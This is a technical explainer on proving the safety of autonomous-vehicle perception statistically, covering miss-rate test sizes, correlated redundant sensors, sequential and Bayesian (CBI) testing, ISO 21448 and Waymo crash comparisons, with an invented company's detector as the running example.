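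The study's final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At ten frames per second, that is about one crash in 126 hours, roughly 800 times the invented company's limit. The study was meant to demonstrate the method, and it deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that every dangerous series ends in a crash. Still, a detector that misses 5% of frames is hard to defend with frame statistics alone.

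In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), Czarnecki and Kuwajima develop the idea further by working backwards from a dangerous behaviour of the car to the patterns of error that can cause it, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach, whether in one gap or several. The limit on how often the pattern may occur then becomes a requirement on the learned function. The invented company's definition of a miss, with its five consecutive frames, already describes such a pattern.

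### Metrics that account for danger

Many recent papers try to make perception metrics reflect safety. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises average precision for counting all objects within a given range while ignoring safety-relevant information such as their type and speed. A car driving away behind the vehicle therefore counts as much as a pedestrian in front of it. *EPSM* (2025) weights objects by how necessary it is to detect them and how severe a collision would be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines perception quality, object relevance and detection time into one score.

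Single errors can reveal more than a score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a phantom object that stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and a real object that a detector missed for about 16 seconds. Either error could have almost no effect on an average over thousands of frames.

How late a detection can come also depends on the road surface. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) judge detectors by whether they recognise a stop sign while the car still has room to stop. They calculate a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, at 30 miles per hour and with a reaction time of one second. A detector that first recognises the sign from 40 metres away therefore succeeds on dry asphalt but, with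 the same output, fails on wet asphalt.

These metrics can help a developer compare detectors or find dangerous errors. But a score of 0.93 has no unit, so developers can't derive the required score from a limit on collisions per hour. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the acceptance criterion and breaks it down into numerical requirements for perception, which is more useful for setting a target.

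A metric that excludes harmless misses also changes the factors in the chain. Suppose the invented company counts only encounters with pedestrians who are in the car's path or step into it. The encounter rate falls from 2 to 0.4 per hour, but the chance that a miss ends in a collision rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The target remains 10⁻⁴, but it now applies per relevant encounter. If the company changed the encounter rate but kept the old 0.05, it would discount harmless misses twice and allow five times as many misses as it should.

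### Redundant channels

A developer who can't show that one detector meets the target may use two. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either detects a pedestrian. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which is exactly the invented target. Showing that each channel misses at most 1% takes far fewer tests than directly showing a miss rate of at most one in 10,000.

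Everything depends on independence. If p is the failure rate of each channel and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, 11 times the target. The second term is the larger one once ρ exceeds p, so more reliable channels need a lower correlation to get the full benefit of redundancy.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured such correlations between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or simple colour photographs. Networks trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different architecture made almost no difference. Special training could push the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits,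 as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more but still left them far from independent. These were toy tasks with high error rates, so the numbers don't transfer to cameras and lidar on the road, but the results show that separate training is not enough to justify assuming independence.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, calculate the error rate each sensor must achieve when several sensors vote. Their binomial model treats the sensors' errors as independent, while their beta-binomial model adds a correlation ρ, so that an error in one sensor makes errors in the others more likely. In their example, the system may make at most one error in 10⁹ hours, and it passes on an object only if at least two of three sensors report it. If the errors are independent, each sensor may fail about 1.5 × 10⁻³ times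 per hour, which a test on the order of 1,000 hours could check. If they are completely dependent, each sensor must meet the system's target of 10⁻⁹ errors per hour.

Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar because they measure in different ways, and believe the requirement for each sensor would therefore still be much easier to meet. Their formula only partly supports this. With ρ = 0.01, each sensor may fail about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is 34 times the system target but far too low a rate to check in 1,000 hours. They also acknowledge that the model can't represent some extreme forms of dependence and that the dependence between sensor types still has to be studied.

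To measure dependence, a developer has to record both channels on the same encounters. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and sorts the results into four groups: detected by both, by the camera only, by the lidar only, or by neither. Suppose two hypothetical channels each miss 100 of 10,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, the expected number of encounters that both miss is one, but with a correlation of 0.1 it is about 11. The evidence about dependence comes from these shared misses, which are as rare as failures of the whole system. This helps explain why Gottschalk and colleagues find that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly.

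The record should also include the conditions, because they can cause both channels to fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which several sensors may find harder to detect than a moving one, and estimates sensor performance separately for each scenario. Suppose two channels each miss 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 8.2% by night, and 10% of encounters happen at night. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each condition, both miss the same pedestrian in about 6.8 of 10,000 encounters, compared with the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, because both perform worse at night.

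In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (2021), Kryda, Berk and colleagues tested a way to avoid labelling all these data. They estimated sensor reliability from the pattern of agreement between sensors, and report estimates of the same order of magnitude as those from labelled data. But the method needs a suitable model of the dependence between sensors, so it can't independently prove that this dependence is low.

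Redundancy does not protect against some faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the system combines the channels, and calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor appears to work normally. Testing the camera and lidar detectors separately on correctly aligned recordings would not reveal either fault. To claim 10⁻⁴ for the pair, the invented company also has to test the synchronisation, the calibration and the software that combines the two outputs.

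## Calculating what the test results support

To support its claim of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters, the invented company must calculate how many encounters to test and how many misses to allow. The arithmetic is short, but the answer is valid only if the company fixes the rules of the test before seeing any results.

### How many encounters the claim needs

Let p be the probability that the detector misses an encounter. Suppose the encounters are independent and come from the operational profile, which the company will have to defend separately. The probability of no misses in n encounters is then (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the coin tosses, the company needs an n for which a detector exactly at the limit passes at most 5% of the time:

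(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest such n is 29,956.

Under this rule, a single miss fails the detector. To allow up to k misses, the company adds up the probabilities of every result that passes:

P(at most k misses) = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters are the misses. When misses are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the expected number of misses, λ = n × p:

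P(at most k misses) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!).

The Poisson form also works for events in continuous time or distance, where λ is the rate multiplied by the hours or kilometres driven. The probability drops to 5% at λ = 3.00 if the company allows no misses, 4.74 if it allows one and 6.30 if it allows two. Dividing these values of λ by 10⁻⁴ gives about 29,960, 47,400 and 63,000 encounters.

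At two encounters per hour, the zero-miss test takes about 15,000 hours of driving. Testing the limit of 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour directly would take about 300,000 hours without a collision. The zero-miss test is 20 times shorter because the company assumes that only one miss in 20 ends in a collision. To allow for uncertainty in that assumption, the company can use the stricter target of 0.56 misses per 10,000 encounters and 97.5% confidence for each of the two estimates. The zero-miss test then needs about 66,000 encounters, or 33,000 hours of driving.

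### Choosing how many misses to allow

The confidence level limits the risk of passing a bad detector, but a good detector can still fail the test. The table gives the chance of passing for two detectors that satisfy the claim.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,960 | 22% | 74% |
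| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | over 99.9% |

A detector twice as good as the claim requires would fail the zero-miss test 78% of the time. Allowing ten misses reduces that to 23%, but takes nearly six times as many encounters. For a detector ten times as good as required, allowing a single miss is probably enough. The company can use development tests to guess its detector's miss rate, and then write down the number of encounters and allowed misses. If it guesses a miss rate of one in 20,000, improving the detector may be cheaper than running the longer test.

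Alternatively, the company can fix only the number of encounters and report an upper limit on the miss rate. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the miss rate p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 5%. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial probabilities directly. The usual normal approximation does not work here because it gives an upper limit of zero after zero misses.

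Suppose the company tests 60,000 encounters. With one miss, the upper limit is 0.79 per 10,000 and the result supports the claim. With three misses, the observed rate is only 0.5 per 10,000, but the upper limit is 1.29, so the result does not support the claim. A two-sided 95% interval for three misses runs from 0.10 to 1.46. Its upper end is higher because the interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so a report should say which kind of limit it gives.

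### Testing on after a miss

With two misses in 60,000 encounters, the upper limit is 1.05 per 10,000, which is slightly too high. About 3,000 more encounters without a miss would bring it below 1, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that a conventional test does not allow the company to add them, because each extension gives an unacceptable system another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose the company plans a zero-miss test of 29,960 encounters but extends it to 47,400 after one miss and to 63,000 after a second. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first stage. The first extension adds 2.6 percentage points, from cases with one miss in the first stage and none afterwards. The second adds 1.8 points, for a total of 9.4%, so the company would report 95% confidence when it has less than 91%. If it kept extending the test without end, a detector exactly at the limit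 would eventually pass.

Starting again from zero with the same detector has the same flaw. A detector exactly at the limit has a 14% chance of passing the zero-miss test at least once in three attempts. Repairing the detector before each new test is legitimate, but an assessor still needs to know about the failed tests, because if a company tests ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

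The company can avoid the problem by planning the extension in advance and dividing the 5% risk between the stages. For example, it could accept the detector after 36,900 encounters with no misses, or after 55,700 with at most one. Each rule alone has a 2.5% risk of passing a detector at the limit, so their combined risk is at most 5%. Allowing the early decision means that a detector with one miss needs 55,700 encounters instead of 47,400.

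Abraham Wald, a statistician, published a more flexible method in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester names a bad rate and a good rate, and after every encounter calculates how much more probable the results are under the good rate. If the bad rate is 1 in 10,000 and the good rate 1 in 50,000, this ratio is approximately

(1/5)ᵏ × e^(0.00008 × n)

after n encounters with k misses. The company accepts the detector once the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to one tenth.

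With no misses, the ratio reaches 20 after about 37,450 encounters. Each miss divides the ratio by five, and the detector then needs about 20,100 more encounters to make up for it. Two misses in the first 11,450 encounters lead to rejection.

For a detector exactly at the bad rate, the ratio averages 1 at every stage. If it reached 20 in more than one test in 20, the average would exceed 1. The risk of accepting such a detector is therefore at most 5%, however often the company checks the results. By the same reasoning, the risk of rejecting a detector at the good rate is at most 10%. Wald's own thresholds are slightly different and keep the error rates approximately at the chosen levels.

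The number of encounters needed depends heavily on the choice of the good rate. If it were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, acceptance without a miss would take about 59,900 encounters. Both rates must be at least as strict as the claim. Betschinske and colleagues found that a published method for driver assistance breaks this rule by comparing a barely acceptable system with a worse one. The method needs less driving, but it does not keep the chance of passing an unacceptable system within the stated limit.

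They also calculate that, at 99% confidence, Wald's test can be shorter than the shortest conventional test only if it fails good systems about 92% of the time. Their formula assumes the test can end only when an event occurs. If it can also end during a stretch without events, as in the invented example, Wald's test is shorter once it fails the good detector more often than the zero-miss test does, which here means more than 45% of the time. Few companies would want either failure rate. The practical advantage of a sequential test is that a miss doesn't force the company to start again.

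### The emergency braking example in ISO 21448

The emergency braking example in ISO 21448, which takes its limit on unintended braking from human rear-end collisions, also uses the zero-event calculation. To find the average distance between such collisions, the developer divides a high estimate of the total distance driven in a year by a low estimate of the number of collisions. This gives the longest plausible distance and therefore the strictest target. A safety factor can make the target even stricter, and another factor adjusts for human collisions that followed justified braking.

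If A is the resulting limit on unintended braking per kilometre and α is one minus the confidence level, the car must cover

τ = −ln(α) / A

kilometres without a single unintended braking event. As an invented illustration, suppose A is one event per million kilometres. The test then takes 3.0 million kilometres at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. If the car brakes without cause before the end, it fails the test. Depending on how serious the event was, the developer has to modify the system and begin a new test.

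ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, and raising this to 99% would multiply the required test distance by 4.6. The formula gives a factor of about 4.2 for an increase from 67%, and 4.6 for an increase from 63%. Either starting level is low, since even at 67%, a system that brakes without cause exactly as often as the limit allows would pass one test in three.

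The distance is manageable for driver assistance because rear-end collisions are fairly common. Tolerable rates for serious accidents in highly automated driving are much lower, so the formula gives distances that no developer can drive before release. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. This doesn't follow from the formula, though it may be a sensible engineering compromise.

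### Ways to reduce test driving

The cost of these distances led Betschinske and colleagues to review ten ways of reducing them. Continental, a car parts supplier with an obvious interest in shorter tests, funded the work. They judged each approach by four criteria:

- whether a developer can quantify the reduction;
- what could make the result invalid;
- which data, proofs or methods are still missing;
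- whether the approach works without knowledge of the system's internals.

They describe their ratings as subjective. Sequential testing did well on every criterion except validity, where they rated it neutral because developers can easily apply it wrongly. Lowering the required confidence is simple and easy to quantify, but they think it could count as negligence without a good justification. Switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving, because any reduction depends on the prior beliefs. The table summarises five other approaches.

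| Approach | How it could save driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a more frequent precursor | False predictions of a collision are more common than false braking, so a developer can estimate their rate sooner | The chance that a false prediction leads to braking may differ from that in the older system that supplied the data |
| Choosing demanding routes | Failures occur more often, and weights then correct the estimate | No published road test has quantified a reduction this way |
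| Extreme value analysis | The distribution of near misses gives an estimate of the collision rate | The estimate depends heavily on how the developer measures a near miss |
| Replaying recorded drives | New software can run on old sensor data | No validated method converts the data when the sensors change |
| Testing selected scenarios | Testers can produce rare situations deliberately | There is no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

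Some of these methods could save a lot of test driving. In studies of ordinary traffic, extreme value analysis needed much less driving than a conventional test would to produce collision rates consistent with accident statistics. But the method's assumptions have to hold for each new system, and checking them takes data too. When testing uses demanding routes and the detector fails more often on one street, the developer has to know whether the street caused the failures or only coincided with them. The developer can safely leave out conditions in which the system is always inactive.

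Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every approach has missing elements or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They expect scenario tests to become central, but even these need road data to show which situations occur and whether the scenarios cover them. Their conclusion is a judgement about published methods, not a proof that no replacement can exist, but it gives developers good reason to combine several approaches and keep some road driving.

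### From 275 million miles to today's fleets

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-event formula to deaths. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out, the calculation assumes a finished version of the car in unchanging conditions, whereas developers usually update their cars during road testing.

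Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost covered that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as known.

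| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human rate. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

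Percentages for single cities need more care because the expected number of crashes can be small. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have about ten such crashes over the miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so having none is strong evidence that its fleet has a lower rate. In Atlanta the expected number is only 1.9, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

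The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions for all three outcomes. For crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96% for any reported injury (interval 87% to 99%) and 91% for airbag deployment (interval 76% to 98%).

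Researchers outside Waymo reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). The judgements are subjective, but the method doesn't require estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

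The injury rate is lower partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries did. Together, the analyses are strong evidence that this fleet has had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on comparable streets. As Teoh and colleagues note, this does not make the cars "safe" in every sense, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

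### What the fleet miles show about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much more limited. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. They counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average about 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes and would have none about a third of the time.

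A fleet with the human rate would average about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death and does not report fatal crashes separately, so between zero and three were fatal. Zero would be strong evidence of a lower rate, because a fleet with the human rate would have no fatal crashes only about 0.25% of the time. Three would not be strong evidence, because such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

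It therefore means little that 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure applies only if the fleet has had no deaths and one unchanging system drove all the miles. It is also based on a national fatality rate that includes freeways.

### Why a fleet result does not certify a component or a new release

Waymo's totals pool every version of its software and hardware. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but it doesn't establish the crash rate of the latest release. Waymo says it decides before deployment whether a release is safe enough, using its safety framework and safety case, and later uses the crash statistics to check that process.

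Suppose a new release has driven five million miles. Human drivers would average about 19 injury crashes over that distance, so a large improvement would already be visible. But they would average only about one crash with serious injury or death, so having none would be very weak evidence that the release is safer. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the human average, the release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week and could cover that distance fairly quickly, but only with the release already on the road.

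More driving isn't enough to establish how well a single component performs, because crash records don't show how often it fails. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian crashes with injuries, compared with about 93 expected at the human rate. This result could come from a pedestrian detector that rarely misses anyone, or from a mediocre one combined with other sensors, cautious planning and low speeds. If another manufacturer used the same detector in a car without those protections, its misses could cause many more injuries.

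Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo later starts operating. They could not calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Waymo's record shows that a driverless fleet can achieve low injury rates in some cities, but the invented company cannot use that record in place of any of the 29,960 encounters.

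## Adding evidence from before the tests

The zero-miss test requires 29,956 encounters even if the assessor already knows a good deal about the detector, such as how it performed in simulation and how similar detectors turned out. Strigini (2021) concludes from Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles that assessors have to count everything they know before the driving starts, and warns that the case may still be very hard to make. Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to do this, by expressing this knowledge as a prior and updating it with the test results.

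### The beliefs hidden in a convenient prior

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of miss rates, and nobody can justify that much detail for a pedestrian detector. Assessors therefore often use a standard prior. The uniform prior treats all miss rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, puts more weight near 0 and 1.

The uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior both look neutral, but the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the detector misses more than half of all pedestrians, and only a 0.01% chance that the claim that it misses at most one in 10,000 is true. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance that the claim is true to 0.64%. If the detector misses no pedestrians in the test, reaching 95% posterior confidence in the claim takes 29,955 encounters with the uniform prior and about 19,200 with the Jeffreys prior.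 The company could therefore shorten its test by more than a third by choosing the Jeffreys prior, without learning anything about the detector.

The choice of prior matters less as failures accumulate. In Zhao and colleagues' calculations for deaths per mile, the Jeffreys prior requires 18% fewer miles than the uniform prior after one death, but only 1% fewer after 43. A car fit for release should have few or no serious failures in testing, which is when the choice of prior affects the required mileage most.

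### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which avoids the need for a complete prior. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and CBI finds the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives.

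The beliefs can take several forms. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists confidence that the failure rate is below some bound, confidence that the system never fails, and confidence that it would pass a given number of tests. Zhao and colleagues use three numbers:

- the engineering goal ε, a failure rate that the developers aimed for and that is stricter than the claim;
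- the prior confidence θ, which is the probability, before road testing, that the system meets this goal;
- the lowest possible failure rate.

For a learned driving function, the third number should be above zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that nobody can expect software that relies on imperfect machine learning to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

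Let p be the claimed bound, and suppose the system completes n independent trials without a failure. Any probability that a prior places between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst-case prior places none there. It puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The posterior confidence is then

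θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This is the same calculation as for the bag of good and bad coins. Here, though, the result doesn't depend on believing that only two kinds of detector exist, because every other prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives at least as much confidence.

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to the same American death rate as Kalra and Paddock, with an engineering goal 100 times better than that rate. The table shows how much failure-free testing 95% confidence requires in their example and for the invented detector, whose developers aimed for one miss in 100,000 encounters, ten times better than the claim.

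| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 57,100 |
| 50% | 273 million | 32,700 |
| 80% | 144 million | 17,300 |
| 90% | 69 million | 8,300 |
| Classical test, no prior | 275 million | 29,960 |

The required driving falls from 275 to 69 million miles because the assessor starts with 90% confidence and needs the driving only to raise it to 95%. An assessor who starts with 95% needs no driving. The two 95% figures also mean different things, so the table compares the miles required by two decision rules that do not provide the same guarantee.

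CBI also limits the claims that a clean test record can support. Suppose the invented detector passes a million encounters without a miss. A classical calculation gives an upper limit of about three misses per million. CBI still gives zero confidence in any bound below the goal of one in 100,000, because the stated beliefs allow a prior that puts no probability below the goal, and test results can't raise a probability of zero. To claim a bound below the goal, the assessor has to justify a further belief, such as a 10% chance that the miss rate is at most one in a million. CBI can support a bound just above the goal, but this takes many encounters. With 80% prior confidence, a bound of 1.5 in 100,000 takes about 312,000 miss-free encounters, compared with 200,000 in a classical test.

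### What one failure does

When there are failures, the worst-case prior still has two points, but their positions can change. After a single failure, the part of the prior that meets the goal usually moves from ε to the lowest possible failure rate. An almost perfect system would hardly ever fail, so under this prior a failure counts heavily against the claim. The lowest possible rate therefore has a large effect on the result, whereas it has none without failures.

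Suppose the invented company is 80% confident before the tests that the detector meets its goal, and puts the lowest possible miss rate at one in a million. After 17,300 encounters without a miss, its confidence in the claim is 95%. If the detector misses the next pedestrian, that confidence falls to 18%. Returning to 95% takes about 62,300 encounters in total, with no further miss, whereas the classical test that allows one miss takes 47,400. If the lowest possible rate were one in 100 million, the total would be about 107,700.

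The effect is larger for deaths because the lowest possible rate is much smaller. With Zhao and colleagues' numbers and 90% prior confidence, if a death occurs just after the first 69 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 1.5 billion more miles without another. This assumes that the company attributes the death to bad luck, keeps its prior beliefs and doesn't change the car.

A strong prior therefore shortens the test if no failures occur, but can lengthen it after a failure. The company has to choose between CBI and the classical method before it sees any results, as with the other rules of the test.

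### A prior can be cautious about only one quantity

An assessor may want the probability that the detector misses the next pedestrian, instead of the confidence that its miss rate is below a bound. Each quantity has its own worst-case prior, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the prior for the confidence to calculate the probability gives a result that is too optimistic.

After only 1,000 encounters without a miss, and again with 80% prior confidence in the goal, the worst-case confidence in the claim for the invented detector is 81%. The prior that gives this result puts the 20% doubt just above one miss in 10,000, and with it the probability of missing the next pedestrian is 0.27 in 10,000. The same beliefs also allow the doubt to lie at one miss in about 900 encounters, a rate at which a detector would still pass 1,000 encounters a third of the time. With this second prior, the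 probability of missing the next pedestrian is 0.95 in 10,000, or 3.5 times as high. Using the second prior to calculate confidence in the claim would be the opposite mistake, giving 92% instead of 81%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the same two beliefs, 80% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁵, and also find that 1,000 accident-free trials bring the worst-case probability of an accident in the next trial down to about 10⁻⁴. They argue that early risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety claim is wrong. If an assessor has 99% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹, and the rate could be as high as 10⁻³ otherwise, the worst-case probability of an accident in the first trial is

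0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Demonstrating an even lower rate with the same 99% confidence would leave this figure almost unchanged.

In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) suggested adding a fallback claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. Before any tests, the invented company's beliefs allow a 20% chance that the detector misses every pedestrian. If separate evidence established the fallback claim that it misses at most one in 1,000, the worst-case probability of missing the first pedestrian would fall from 20% to about 0.02%.

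### Records that do not separate types of failure

Some functions can fail in two ways. Suppose the invented car has a safety monitor, a separate program that checks each planned movement and either allows it or brakes. The monitor can miss a hazard or brake without cause, and the company claims that at most one decision in 10,000 is wrong in either way. A log may record that a decision was wrong but not which error the monitor made.

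Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, prove four theorems about this situation. The theorems cover logs that record the type of each failure and logs that don't. For each kind of log, one theorem applies when the assessor can justify a lowest possible rate only for all failures together, and another applies when the assessor can justify separate lowest possible rates for missed hazards and false alarms.

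All four theorems give the same confidence until the first failure, after which they differ. The percentages below are for the invented monitor, with the same prior beliefs as for the detector. The monitor makes 17,300 correct decisions, which brings the confidence to 95%, and then raises one false alarm. The lowest possible failure rate is one in a million overall or, in the last column, half of that for each type of failure.

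| | Lowest rate for all failures together | Lowest rate for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Log without the type | Theorem 1: 18% | Theorem 2: 18% |
| Log with the type | Theorem 3: 0% | Theorem 4: 9% |

The zero arises because the assessor has ruled out a monitor that never fails, but not one that never raises false alarms. Under the worst-case prior, therefore, a monitor good enough to meet the goal fails only by missing hazards. Such a monitor could not have raised the false alarm, so the probability that this monitor meets the goal drops to zero, and later correct decisions cannot raise it.

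The log without the type gives 18%, even though CBI is designed for caution. CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor puts into it. Without the type, the calculation uses the combined probability of both failures, which is never zero. For any single prior, the resulting confidence is a weighted average of the values the possible complete logs would give, so it can be higher than the lowest of them.

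When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split between missed hazards and false alarms, and reporting the lowest. Two failures could be two missed hazards, two false alarms, or one of each. With separate lowest rates, the invented company would report 9% confidence after its one failure if it didn't know the type.

In their example, an assessor has 90% confidence in a goal of about one failure in nine billion decisions, and each type has a lowest possible rate of 10⁻¹⁵. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the assessor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to recover 95% confidence if the log records the type. If it doesn't, the calculation requires roughly a thousandth as many.

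A missed hazard would also have reduced confidence to zero, so an assessor who looks up the type of failure loses all confidence whichever type it was. The two cases rely on different worst-case priors, one in which good monitors never raise false alarms and one in which they never miss hazards, and an assessor need not believe both. The result shows that the stated beliefs are too weak to support any confidence after a failure, but it isn't evidence that the monitor is bad. It is better to respond by justifying a minimum rate for each type of error, for example from the errors that the best comparable systems still make. Salako and Muhammad point to benchmark studies in which strong pedestrian detectors still missed people.

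### Releasing the cars in stages

A company can also build its confidence in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) analyse the common practice of starting with a few vehicles and adding more while nothing goes wrong. They calculate the probability that a limited amount of future operation will be free of mishaps, which is easier to support than a bound on the lifetime accident rate.

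In the simplest version, the assessor has prior confidence P₀ that the design will never cause a mishap. After an amount T of operation without one, the worst-case probability of completing a further amount F is the lowest value, over all failure rates q, of

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ᵀ⁺ᶠ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ᵀ].

The result depends only on the prior confidence P₀ and the ratio of future operation F to past operation T. To have 95% confidence in a fifth as much operation as the fleet has already completed, the assessor needs 50% prior confidence. For an equal amount they need 82%, and for five times as much they need 92%. For 100 times as much they need about 95%, so the past operation adds almost nothing to their confidence.

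Nobody can plausibly have much confidence that a car on public roads will never cause an accident, so for early testing Bishop and colleagues use confidence in a very low accident rate. In their example, a decision maker has 80% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre, and wants 90% confidence that the next stage will be free of accidents. Each stage can then be up to about three times as long as all previous operation. For example, one car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 car-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. This calculation treats the very low rate as zero, an approximation that holds for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres, over which a rate of 10⁻⁸ adds at most a 1% chance of an accident.

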